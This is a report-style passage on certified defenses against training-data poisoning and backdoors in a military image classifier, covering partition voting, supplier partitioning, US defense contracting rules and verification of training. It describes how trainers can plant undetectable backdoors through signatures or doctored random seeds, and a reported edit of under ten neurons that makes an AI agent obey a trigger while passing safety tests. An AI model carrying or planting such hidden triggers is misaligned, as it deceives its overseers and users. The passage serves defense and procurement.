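The value of a certificate depends on how the contract divides the work. The table lists six ways of buying the vehicle classifier and, for each, the assumption the certificate depends on.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer trains on photographs from many sources, a few of them bad | The number of bad photographs is within the certified size | Often |
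| A subcontractor only labels photographs that the buyer trusts | The number of false labels is within the certified size | For one annotator, but not for a whole firm |
| One vendor curates the whole dataset | The number of bad photographs is within the certified size | Not if the vendor is dishonest |
| The vendor also trains the model and delivers the weights | The agreed training procedure produced the model | The buyer cannot tell from the model |
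| The base models share a pretrained network from elsewhere | The pretrained network is clean | The certificate gives no evidence either way |
| The vendor also supplies the test set | The test photographs are typical and have the right labels | Unknown, so certified accuracy means little |

### Bad samples and bad labels

The proofs cover a buyer who gathers photographs from many sources and trains the model in-house. Suppose 200 sources supply 250 photographs each, and a stranger slips eight doctored ones into the collection. Every DPA answer with a certified size of eight or more is the same answer the buyer would have got without the doctored photographs.

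The weak point is the limit of eight. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that an attacker can always post more poisoned samples online and can pose as many different users. A buyer can make a limit more believable by accepting only a few photographs from each source, but this works only if the buyer can tell the sources apart.

If a subcontractor only labels photographs that the buyer trusts, the larger SS-DPA certificates apply. The median certificate on CIFAR-10, 392 flipped labels, would cover a bribed annotator who handled 300 photographs, but not the annotator's employer, who can change all 50,000 labels. The buyer can cheaply reduce this risk by having three firms label every photograph and keeping the majority label. A single corrupt firm can then change a label only where the two honest firms disagree.

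### Ten thousand photographs from one vendor

Suppose that one vendor supplies 10,000 of the 50,000 photographs. With 50 partitions, DPA's hash puts about 200 of the vendor's photographs in each, so the vendor can influence every base model. DPA can certify against at most 25 insertions or deletions, and the vendor controls 400 times as many photographs. To certify against 10,000 insertions, the engineer would need at least 20,000 partitions. With 20,000, each partition would hold 2.5 photographs on average, and all the base models would have to agree.

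A vendor that curates the entire dataset has even more control, because it chose every photograph. It can also do harm by leaving photographs out, such as all those of launchers under camouflage nets. Newer certificates against triggers do not help, because methods such as the one in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* still depend on how many training samples were changed.

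The buyer could try to establish a limit on the number of bad photographs by inspecting a sample. If more than 25 of the vendor's 10,000 photographs are bad, a random check of 1,000 has at most about a 6% chance of missing them all. The check works only if the inspectors can recognize a bad photograph. They might catch junk and false labels, but they would probably miss clean-label poison.

### A vendor that also trains the model

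If the vendor trains the model, the buyer has only the vendor's word that it followed the procedure described in the proof. Suppose the vendor delivers 50 base models and has planted the same backdoor in each, so that all 50 vote "truck" when a panel appears on a launcher's roof. The formula then gives a certified size of 24, the highest possible for "truck" under the tie-breaking order.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes two ways for a trainer to hide a backdoor from the buyer. The first uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer takes any finished classifier and adds a component that changes the answer when the faint details of the input contain a valid signature. As long as the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier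 and the original differ. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The guarantee applies only to buyers who can query the model but not examine its weights, where the extra component might be noticeable.

The second way withstands an examination of the weights. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. The paper proves this for two simple kinds of model:

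- **Random Fourier features.** The model passes the input through randomly chosen waves and learns only how to combine the results. The backdoor stays hidden if a noisy problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard to solve.
- **Random ReLU networks.** These have a single hidden layer of simple units with random weights. Here the assumption is that it is hard to find a faint, sparse pattern in random data.

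Under these assumptions, no efficient test, including an accuracy test, can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one, even if the buyer has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The buyer also can't count on a little further training to remove a backdoor, since the paper shows that the signature backdoor can survive it. It was an open question whether the other kind can too.

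A DPA certificate could be technically correct even for a model backdoored through doctored random numbers, because training with those numbers is still a fixed procedure and changing one photograph still affects only one partition. But the backdoor is part of that procedure, so every model the certificate compares contains it. Any proof of how the vendor trained the model would therefore also have to show where the random numbers came from.

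### Replies to the 2022 result

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out in the lattice-based backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger attacks on the same model than the trainer can with the key, so the backdoor, though well hidden, gives the trainer no advantage over an ordinary attacker.

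Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that gives the trainer an advantage and works in networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The trainer tampers only with the randomness of the first layer. If that layer compresses the input strongly, no test can reliably detect the tampering, however much computing power the buyer has. The tampering gives the trainer a secret pattern that can be added to any input to get a very different input with almost the same output. An attacker might use it to make a photo-matching system treat two different things as the same.

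Most image classifiers learn their first layer from data, so they do not meet these conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other recent constructions that target more practical image classifiers but have weaker secrecy guarantees. They also describe a 2024 extension to language models as far too inefficient to use.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that poisoned labels cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. To plant a backdoor through labels, the attacker gives the training algorithm examples with and without the trigger and lets it learn the difference. Anyone else with as many examples could run the same algorithm and learn the same rule. A trigger rule that is too hard for others to learn from examples is therefore also too hard for the attacker's model to learn.

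Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using one secret rule that was easy to learn and one that was cryptographically hard to learn. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

A subcontractor that only labels photographs is therefore less dangerous than one that trains the model. But the result is of limited use before an attack. The defender needs the model's weights and about as many labeled examples of triggered inputs as the attacker used, and a buyer has no examples of a backdoor that nobody has used yet. The proof also does not cover attackers who design the training inputs themselves around a secret, which a vendor that curates the dataset could do.

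Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, try to remove backdoors without finding them. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on some inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. Each calculation uses random numbers, so it rarely involves one of the bad inputs. Repeating the process and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

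Similar proofs exist for tasks whose right answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of such a rule for recognizing vehicles in photographs. The labels of randomly chosen photographs do not determine the label of a particular launcher photograph the way two random sums determine a third.

Goldwasser and colleagues also explain why adding noise to the input does not stop a malicious trainer. The method assumes the model is right about most inputs close to a given input, but a trainer can make the model wrong about all the inputs around a chosen target without noticeably lowering its average accuracy.

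### Edited weights and shared pretrained networks

A saboteur may not need cryptography to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into one that obeys an attacker when a trigger appears. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the edit requires no retraining and that the agent can still behave normally in standard safety tests. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. Anyone who can change the stored weights could make such an edit, including an intruder in an honest vendor's systems.

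The same week, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how an attacker can use either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) to run code on a victim's computer. A poisoning certificate could cover the dataset if the number of bad samples is small enough, but it does not cover the checkpoint.

Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits to a model's weights, but the researchers say no scan can prove a model safe. Reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while an implanted backdoor tends to make large changes in a few places. If a contractor has fine-tuned a public model, the buyer can compare it with the public version. If the vendor trained the model from scratch and planted the backdoor itself, there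 is no clean original to compare it with.

The comparison also fails to protect the buyer if the public model already contained a backdoor. If all the base models start from that model, as the fine-tuned language models did, the backdoor can make them all vote for the same wrong answer.

One remedy is to use several pretrained networks from independent developers. Suppose the 50 base models start from five networks, ten models to each. The launcher photograph gets 36 votes for "rocket launcher", 9 for "tank" and 5 for "truck". At worst, one corrupt network moves ten votes from "rocket launcher" to "tank", leaving 26 to 19. The answer would stay the same even with three poisoned photographs as well, but two corrupt networks could change it. The calculation assumes that the five developers did not build on one another's models or use the same poisoned data.

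### A vendor that supplies the test set

The certificate for a photograph does not depend on the photograph's true label, so a misleading test set cannot make it false. Certified accuracy is easier to manipulate. Suppose the classifier labels every photograph correctly, with a certified size of 20 for clear ones and 2 for hazy ones. If 30% of the photographs in actual use are clear, the median certified size is 2, but a vendor whose test set is 60% clear photographs can report a median of 20.

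The vendor can also hide errors. If it labels a new type of launcher "truck" in both the training set and the test set, the classifier's wrong answers count as correct and may have large certificates, so the buyer needs its own labeled photographs to measure accuracy. The buyer can compute certificates for photographs from the field without labels if it can run the base models and knows how the vendor trained them.

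### Counting suppliers instead of samples

DPA fails against the vendor with 10,000 photographs because the hash spreads them over every partition. The natural fix is to put all of a supplier's data in one partition, so that a corrupt supplier can affect only one base model. The certified limit is then a number of corrupt suppliers, regardless of how many photographs each one poisoned.

The proof needs only a small change. Levine and Feizi require a sample's partition to depend only on the sample, and the buyer can treat the supplier's name as part of the sample. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* states the condition more generally. A partition vote can certify against the corruption of any kind of object, in this case a supplier's whole delivery, as long as each object's partition does not depend on the other objects.

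Suppose nine suppliers each deliver a set of photographs, and the buyer trains one base model on each set. The table shows the worst that corrupt suppliers could do to a 7-to-2 vote and to a unanimous vote.

| Suppliers that turn corrupt | Starting from 7 to 2 | Starting from 9 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 2 | 9 to 0 |
| 1 | 6 to 3 | 8 to 1 |
| 2 | 5 to 4 | 7 to 2 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 6 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 to 6 | 5 to 4 |
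| 5 | 2 to 7 | 4 to 5 |

The 7 to 2 vote tolerates two corrupt suppliers, and the unanimous vote tolerates four. As with DPA, the buyer can compute the certificate from deliveries that may already be poisoned, without knowing which suppliers are corrupt. Replacing a supplier's entire delivery counts as one change, because the new photographs go into the same partition as the old ones.

The same arithmetic works when the vendors train the models. If nine vendors each deliver a finished model and the buyer runs the vote, a 7 to 2 result still tolerates two corrupt vendors, even if their backdoors are undetectable, because the arithmetic already allows for a corrupt vendor having complete control of its model's vote. This seems the most direct answer to malicious trainers, but the buyer has to pay for nine models, and the vendors must not all start from the same pretrained network.

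### Evidence from federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train on their own data and send weight updates to a server that combines them into one model. Cao, Zhang and colleagues developed a certified version in *FLCert* (2022), partly funded by the US Army Research Office. They note that certificates based on the number of poisoned samples are no use here, because a single malicious client can poison any number of its own samples.

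FLCert sorts clients into groups by a hash of their user IDs. Each group trains its own model, and the models vote. A malicious client can affect only its own group, so DPA's formula applies with clients in place of samples. The guarantee also covers clients that send false updates instead of training honestly.

In one test, Cao and colleagues divided the MNIST digits evenly among 1,000 clients in 500 groups. Certified accuracy was 81% against 100 malicious clients. Those clients held about 6,000 images, a tenth of the training set. Ordinary DPA with 500 partitions can certify against at most 250 inserted images. A single model trained by all the clients was more accurate without an attack, but its certified accuracy fell to zero with one malicious client.

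A military buyer will not have 1,000 interchangeable suppliers, so another test of FLCert is closer to its position. That test used data from the smartphones of 30 people to recognize activities such as walking or standing. A version of FLCert that draws groups at random could certify some answers against 8 malicious clients out of 30, but it needed 500 groups of two clients. With only 15 groups, the estimates of the vote shares were too rough to certify any answer against even one malicious client.

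### Partitions by date

Wang and Feizi's Temporal Aggregation partitions the data by date. The buyer trains a new base model each period, for example every month, on the data from the last few periods, and the most recent models vote. The certificate covers attacks that either lasted no longer than a set time or began no earlier than a set time before the end of data collection, no matter how many samples were poisoned.

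Suppose 25 monthly models vote, and each was trained on three months of data. An intruder who poisons a supplier's data for two months can affect four models, because the three-month windows overlap. A unanimous result holds even if 12 votes change, so it is certified against any attack lasting up to ten months. It is also certified against any attack that began within the last 12 months, because such an attack can have reached only the newest 12 models.

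This would suit a buyer whose supplier is honest but might suffer a temporary break-in. It offers no protection if the supplier cheats throughout the contract or if the whole dataset arrives at once.

The proof assumes that attackers cannot directly set the dates on their samples. Wang and Feizi suggest that a company can use the day it first saw each sample as the date. An attacker can still hold back genuine samples and submit them later, but the proof allows for this as long as both the original and new dates fall within the attack period.

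Wang and Feizi built a test for the method from 191,939 news headlines published over 71 months. The models had to assign each month's headlines to one of 41 categories after training only on earlier months. Most categories appeared in only some of the months, which points to a drawback of the method. If a new launcher appears in the data, only the newest models will have been trained on it. If all the older models classify it as a truck, a vote of 25 models will take 13 months to identify it correctly, because a vote that can withstand 12 months of poisoned data will also resist 12 months of accurate new data.

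### Few, unequal and specialized suppliers

When each model learns from only one supplier's data and the models vote on answers, a buyer with three suppliers can tolerate at most one corrupt supplier, and only for answers on which all three models agree. A buyer with one supplier cannot use this defense. Even nine suppliers may be too few for good accuracy, because each model trains on only part of the data. In Wang and Feizi's ImageNet tests, splitting the data into nine partitions reduced accuracy from 52.5% to 23.6%.

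Training each model on data from several suppliers gives it more to learn from, but the certificate then covers fewer corrupt suppliers. Nine suppliers form 36 pairs, and the buyer could train a model on each pair. Two corrupt suppliers can affect 15 of these models, so if the vote would otherwise be unanimous, the original answer would still win by at least 21 to 15. Three can affect 21, which is enough to change the answer. The certificate for a unanimous vote therefore covers two corrupt suppliers, compared with four when each model uses one supplier's data.

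The buyer can also improve accuracy by adding its own trusted photographs. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* distinguishes objects known to be clean from those that may be poisoned, and only those that may be poisoned have to stay in separate partitions. Every model can therefore learn from the trusted photographs without weakening the certificate. A large enough trusted collection would help most where the suppliers deliver few photographs.

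The label-flipping certificates of Mohgaonkar and colleagues can be large even with 10 partitions, so they would help a buyer with a few suppliers that are mostly honest but employ some bad annotators. They do not raise the number of wholly corrupt suppliers the vote can tolerate, because such a supplier can flip every label in its partition.

When suppliers deliver unequal amounts of data, the buyer has to decide how to weight their votes. Suppose one supplier delivers 42,000 photographs and eight others deliver 1,000 each. With one vote per supplier, eight poorly trained models can outvote the only good one. The buyer could instead split the large delivery among four models, making 12 votes in total. A unanimous result would then survive the corruption of the large supplier and one small one, or of any five small ones. This gives the large supplier more influence over the answer, so the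 certificate has to state which combinations of suppliers it covers.

Specialization is harder to deal with. If each supplier covers one region or one sensor, perhaps only one model has learned to recognize desert vehicles in infrared, and the outputs of the other eight are guesses. Cao and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem. When they gave clients different mixtures of digits, certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients fell from 81% to 74%.

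Models could abstain on photographs outside their supplier's region. If three of the nine models recognize the launcher and six abstain, the 3 to 0 result tolerates one corrupt supplier. It would not tolerate two, because one of the three could switch to "tank" while a corrupt supplier from another region stopped abstaining and also voted "tank", making the vote a 2 to 2 tie. To tolerate *r* corrupt suppliers, the buyer needs at least 2*r* + 1 suppliers whose models can recognize the vehicle. If only one supplier has photographed it, no voting rule can protect the buyer if that supplier is corrupt.

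Labeling contracts avoid most of these difficulties because the buyer decides who labels what. The buyer can randomly divide 50,000 trusted photographs among nine firms, so each gets about 5,600 with a similar mixture of regions and vehicles. As in SS-DPA, each base model can learn from all the images but only one firm's labels. If all nine models agreed, their answer would stay the same even if four firms, which together label about 22,000 photographs, were corrupt. On CIFAR-10, SS-DPA's base models reached 86% accuracy with about 200 labels each, so models with thousands of labels should agree often.

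### Shared subcontractors and forged records

Nine suppliers may not be independent of one another. Suppose three of the seven suppliers whose models voted "rocket launcher" use the same labeling firm. If that firm is corrupt, it can turn a vote of 7 to 2 into 4 to 5, even though the certificate appears to tolerate two corrupt suppliers. A buyer that knows about the connection can merge the three deliveries into one partition, or keep them separate and count the labeling firm as one party with three votes. Such connections are difficult to find because suppliers may not know their own subcontractors' subcontractors.

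Public data can connect suppliers in the same way. If all nine download pictures from the same website, one poisoned picture can reach every partition. DPA's ordinary hash prevents this for identical copies by sending them all to a single partition.

Removing duplicates across suppliers can break the proof. If the buyer discards a photograph because another supplier delivered it first, a corrupt supplier can get an honest supplier's photographs discarded by submitting copies of them first. One supplier's delivery would then affect another's partition. Comparing each delivery with a list of public photographs that the buyer drew up in advance would be safer.

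All of these methods rely on accurate records of where the data came from. FLCert uses IDs that clients cannot change after registering, but Cao and colleagues warn that an attacker could simulate many smartphones on one powerful computer. The equivalent in a military purchase is a broker that sells through five front companies and so controls five votes out of nine. If a prime contractor delivers nine folders under nine suppliers' names but was able to alter all of them, the buyer should count them as coming from one supplier.

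The buyer can make forgery harder by contracting with each supplier separately, assigning the partition numbers itself and receiving the files directly. Digital signatures would let the buyer check that nobody has changed a file since the supplier signed it, but the buyer would still have to investigate who owns the supplier and who took the photographs. Dates are easier to protect, because the buyer can record when each file arrived.

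## Writing and checking a poisoning requirement in a military purchase

A buyer who wants these protections has to write them into the contract, because US purchasing rules do not yet provide them. Congress has ordered the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) to write security rules for the AI it buys that cover data poisoning. As far as public sources show, the Department had not published them by early December 2026.

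### What US rules require

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual US defense law, was enacted on December 18, 2025. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of security standards for AI. The framework must cover supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", and tampering with AI systems. The Secretary must then amend the DFARS, the Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, or take similar action to make contractors follow the framework.

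Section 1513 covers training data, code and weights as well as the finished model, but it applies only to companies that have an agreement with the Department and develop, deploy, store or host the AI. A labeling firm hired by the prime contractor has no such agreement, so the rules would probably affect it only if the prime contractor had to pass them on.

Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) also requires a cybersecurity policy for all the Department's AI, and section 1533 requires a standard way to assess AI models.

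| Section | What the Department must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Put an AI cybersecurity policy in place | June 16, 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on its AI security practices and their gaps | August 31, 2026 |
| 1513 | Write the AI security framework and apply it to contractors | None |
| 1513 | Update Congress on progress | June 16, 2026 |
| 1533 | Finish the standard assessment framework | June 1, 2027 |
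| 1533 | Assess the major AI systems it uses | January 1, 2028 |

Neither section 1512 nor section 1513 requires a certified poisoning size. Section 1512 lists model tampering and supply-chain attacks among the threats to address, but not data poisoning. That appears in section 1513, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) places it under section 1512. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that Congress set no performance thresholds in section 1533 either. They add that a "major" system needs at least 500 users a year within the Department, so a vehicle classifier used by a small team of imagery analysts might not qualify.

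The US military has paid for some of the research on certificates through the Army Research Laboratory and GARD, a DARPA program on protecting AI from deception.

Section 1513 could take years to affect contracts. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares the section with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Department's program for checking contractors' cybersecurity. CMMC began with the fiscal 2020 defense act, and the Department did not finalize it until autumn 2025.

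Congress wanted the AI framework to extend existing programs such as CMMC, but the Department has since cut CMMC back. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the program's second phase, due to start in November, and began reviewing its burden on contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The same month, the Department of Defense (2026) told contracting officers to work with the offices they buy for on removing or revising CMMC requirements in new and existing contracts. The deadline for the first update on section 1513 had passed by then, as the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* pointed out.

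Section 1513 also requires the Secretary to weigh better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Department to favor speed. They cite a January 2026 strategy memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth that includes the line "speed wins".

### Powers a buyer already has

The Department of War's general supply-chain rules may be more useful to a buyer for now. Its *Class Deviation* put a new DFARS Part 240 into effect on February 1, 2026. Section 240.271 defines supply-chain risk to include the risk that an adversary may "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into a national security system. That definition fits a backdoor, though the section doesn't mention AI or training data.

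Under this section, certain senior officials can exclude a bidder that gets an unacceptable rating on supply-chain risk, or stop a contractor from using a particular subcontractor. They first need a joint recommendation based on an intelligence risk assessment, and they must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They must also notify Congress. A buyer could perhaps make certified accuracy part of the supply-chain rating, but the rule was not written for this purpose, and lawyers would have to check whether it allows this.

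Other provisions exclude suppliers by identity. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation* (2026), revised in June, implements bans on certain contracts with Chinese military companies. Such bans may keep out a hostile vendor, but they don't limit how much damage an approved vendor's data can do.

Proposals for fiscal 2027 put more emphasis on reporting. A House subcommittee draft would combine incident reporting, vulnerability management and protected disclosure, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot program for automated tools that manage the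 security of AI systems' data. The bill text is dated December 8 and was not yet law.

### Terms for the vehicle classifier

A requirement that says only "the model shall resist data poisoning" is impossible to check. For the vehicle classifier, with 50,000 photographs and a DPA vote of 50 base models, the contract could include these terms:

1. The attacker may insert or delete any photographs, with any content and labels. Each insertion or deletion counts as one change, and an altered photograph counts as two.
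2. On the buyer's test photographs, at least 50% of answers must be correct and certified against up to and including nine changes. The same must hold for the rocket launchers alone.
3. The buyer sets the partition rule before any photographs arrive.
4. The base models may not share anything computed from the delivered photographs.
5. The contractor must list every pretrained component and where it came from.
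6. The buyer may run every base model on any photograph the system processes.

The first term is the threat model. To make it more detailed, the buyer could adapt the four limits that Rose and Oprea use. They also suggest describing protection as a region containing every combination of limits under which the model's answer stays the same. For example, allowing larger changes to the input may mean allowing fewer altered training samples. A buyer worried about triggers could ask for certified accuracy at several combinations. Rose and Oprea assume an attacker who only replaces samples, so a buyer who gets photographs from a broker would also need a limit on insertions and deletions.

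The requirement needs the words "up to and including" because papers count changes differently. In *Run-Off Election*, a certificate of 10 guarantees the answer against fewer than ten changes, while in most of the other work a certified poisoning size of 10 covers all ten. The contract also has to state whether the partition rule uses the label. *Run-Off Election* defines its DPA hash on the image alone but its Finite Aggregation hash on the image and its label. If the rule uses the label, relabeling a photograph can move it to another partition, so one false label counts as two changes.

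The figures in the second term match Levine and Feizi's result on CIFAR-10, which also has 50,000 training pictures, so they are a plausible starting point. A buyer should first estimate how many bad photographs could realistically get into the collection, then check whether the dataset can support a certificate covering that many. If the estimate is 500, no vote of 50 models can meet the requirement, and the buyer needs a different arrangement of suppliers.

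The last term is necessary because the certificates from an acceptance test do not cover triggered photographs taken later.

### The buyer's test set

The contractor should not see the test photographs, and a firm that had no part in labeling the training data should label the test photographs. The buyer also needs enough photographs to measure certified accuracy reliably. With 2,000 photographs, a measured certified accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If only 100 of the photographs show launchers, the margin for launchers is about ten points, so a contractor could pass or fail that part of the requirement by luck.

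If a contractor submits 20 equally good classifiers and keeps the one with the highest score, chance alone can add about two percentage points on a test of 2,000 photographs. A contractor who learns the score after each attempt can also adjust the classifier to the test set, even without seeing it. The buyer should limit the number of attempts or use new photographs each time.

Reporting only overall certified accuracy would let the contractor offset poor results on launchers with good results on cars. The buyer should therefore calculate certified accuracy for each class that matters and for each condition it expects in the field, such as haze or snow.

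### Fixing the partition rule before the data arrive

Suppose the contractor tries 100 partition rules on the delivered photographs and keeps the one with the highest certified accuracy. Each certificate is still correct for that rule. But with clean photographs, the contractor might have kept a different rule, and the classifier might have given a different answer. So the certificate no longer shows that poisoned photographs did not affect the answer.

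The same problem arises if the contractor uses the delivered photographs to choose the number of partitions, the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. The contractor can instead choose these settings using a separate collection that the buyer trusts, and then keep them fixed.

The rule should also stay secret until the photographs are final, so that nobody can aim poisoned photographs at particular partitions. A cryptographic hash function makes both possible by turning a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Anyone with the file can recompute the fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same one. Publishing the fingerprint is a form of cryptographic commitment, because anyone who later receives the file can check that it has not changed.

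The buyer and the contractor could proceed in this order:

1. The buyer picks a long random number for the partition rule and publishes only its fingerprint.
2. The contractor delivers the photographs, labels and training code, or publishes their fingerprints.
3. The buyer reveals the random number and sets the random seeds for training.
4. The contractor trains the base models and delivers them.
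5. The buyer retrains some or all of the models and compares the results.

Either side finds a photograph's partition by combining the buyer's random number with the photograph's fingerprint, hashing the result, and taking the remainder after dividing the hash by 50, as in DPA. The fingerprint should be computed from the image but not the label.

Letting the buyer set the seeds prevents attacks that use doctored random numbers. The contractor could ignore the buyer's seeds, but retraining in the last step would show this.

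### What the buyer needs in order to recompute a certificate

A buyer can apply the certificate formula in seconds, but also has to check that the votes came from the procedure in the proof. Each item below supports a different part of that check.

| What the buyer receives | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|
| Photographs and labels | Which data the contractor says it used, and whether they look right |
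| Fingerprint of each photograph and the partition rule | Whether each photograph is in the right partition and only there |
| Training code, library versions, settings and seeds | Whether retraining gives the same base models |
| All 50 base models | How they vote on any photograph, including new ones from the field |
| Every model's vote on each test photograph | The vote margins and certified accuracy |

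For a run-off vote, the buyer also needs each model's score for every class, and for bagging, the list of photographs in each subsample.

A buyer cannot verify a poisoning certificate from the weights alone, because the files do not record which photographs went into which model. A contractor could train one network on all 50,000 photographs, make 50 slightly different copies and deliver them as the base models. The copies would nearly always agree, so the formula would give certificates close to the maximum of 25, even though a single poisoned photograph could have influenced all 50 copies.

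An honest base model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, so it would be suspicious if all 50 models were as accurate as a network trained on all of it. But a dishonest contractor who submitted copies of such a network could easily make them less accurate.

Some contractors will refuse to hand over their data because of trade secrets or a broker's license. With only the fingerprints, the buyer can still check every partition number and spot exact duplicates, but can't tell whether the photographs are genuine and can't retrain anything. As a compromise, the contractor could open a few partitions that the buyer picks at random after delivery, or an independent laboratory could hold the data and do the retraining. Section 1513 covers training data and code only for the purpose of securing them, and it gives the Department no right to receive copies.

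### Proving how a model was trained

Because DPA trains each base model separately, the buyer can check the training by redoing part of it. The table shows how many of the 50 models could still be fakes after the buyer retrains a random sample and all of them match, allowing a 5% chance of missing a larger number. The last column applies this to the launcher photograph with 36, 9 and 5 votes, whose certificate is 13. A fake model can change one vote, just as a poisoned photograph can, so each possible fake lowers the certificate by one.

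| Models retrained | Fakes that could remain | Poisoned photographs still covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | none |
| 10 | 11 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 8 |
| 40 | 1 | 12 |
| 50 | 0 | 13 |

Retraining a fifth of the models therefore preserves little of the certified guarantee. Retraining all of them takes about as much computing as the contractor's own training run, which took only a few hours on one graphics card in some published tests.

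An exact match is hard to get because graphics cards may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the rounding errors grow as training continues. The contract should therefore specify the hardware, the software versions, and the settings that force the same order of addition every time. If the buyer accepts models that match only approximately, a contractor could hide a small edit within the allowed difference.

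A single large network has no separate base models for the buyer to pick out, so the contractor can instead save the weights at regular intervals and commit to each saved copy, the data used between copies, and the order in which the data was used. The buyer then reruns a few stretches of training and checks that each one leads from one saved copy to the next. Researchers call this record a proof of learning or a proof of training data.

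Such a record makes it difficult to invent a whole training history, but a buyer who checks only part of it can miss a small change. Suppose the contractor divides the run into 1,000 stretches and edits the weights in one of them. A buyer who reruns 50 stretches at random has a 5% chance of picking the edited one. An edit to fewer than ten neurons, like the one Microsoft described, would need only one stretch. Rerunning all 1,000 would catch it but cost as much as the original training.

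A buyer who has the photographs can also check for signs that each base model was trained on its own partition. Models usually do better on samples they were trained on than on new ones. If base model 17 does no better on partition 17 than on the other 49, the contractor probably did not train it as agreed. But the test averages over about 1,000 photographs in each partition, so it can't show whether the contractor secretly added a few extra ones, and a few may be enough to create a backdoor.

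Even a perfect record shows only that the contractor followed the procedure and that the listed code and data produced the weights. If the data contain poisoned photographs, rerunning the training faithfully will reproduce the poisoned model. The certificate adds a limit on what a given number of poisoned photographs could have done under that procedure.

### Signed records of where data came from

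In May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners recommended that organizations track the origin of data in a signed record that can be added to but not rewritten, and use digital signatures to authenticate changes to the data. The guidance is not a purchasing rule. The *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA's director to develop further guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

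For a certificate, a signature mainly helps the buyer count the photographs from each source. If investigators later find that one source was corrupt, the buyer can use the records to count how many photographs came from it and compare that number with each answer's certified size. A signature doesn't show that a photograph was genuine when the broker signed it.

The records also reduce the retraining needed to repair the model. Eight bad photographs can be in at most eight partitions, so the buyer can delete them and retrain at most eight of the 50 base models. With a single ordinary network, the buyer would have to retrain the entire network to be sure of removing their influence.

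### Scanning models for backdoors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a program called TrojAI to develop tools that detect backdoors in finished models. NIST tested the tools on collections of models, some of which had planted backdoors. A buyer who receives only weights may have few other ways to check the model, and a scan could find a backdoor planted by a careless attacker. But a tool's score measures only how well it detects the testers' own backdoors, and a different attacker could hide one that it misses. The undetectable backdoors described in 2022 show that for some models no efficient test could work.

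False alarms are a problem with voting methods because there are so many models to scan. A tool that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would flag two or three of 50 clean base models on average. Rejecting the whole delivery whenever the tool flags a model would be impractical.

The buyer can instead ignore the votes of flagged models without losing the certificate, as long as the buyer chose the tool in advance and the tool examines each model separately. Whether a model votes then depends only on its own partition, so one poisoned photograph can change at most one vote. If the tool flags two models that voted "rocket launcher", the count for the launcher photograph becomes 34, 9 and 5, and the certificate drops from 13 to 12. A tool that flags models for differing from the others would break the proof, because a poisoned photograph in one partition could affect whether another partition's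 model gets a vote.

### Retraining in-house

The buyer can avoid most of these checks by buying the photographs, and perhaps a model design, from the contractor and training the models itself. It then doesn't need to trust the contractor's weights, records or choice of random numbers. The certificate would cover poisoning of the photographs up to the certified size.

The buyer still needs to review the contractor's training code before running it, because the code can plant a backdoor in the model no matter whose computers it runs on. Standard published code with a short list of settings is easier to review than a contractor's private software, and it may work nearly as well for a vehicle classifier.

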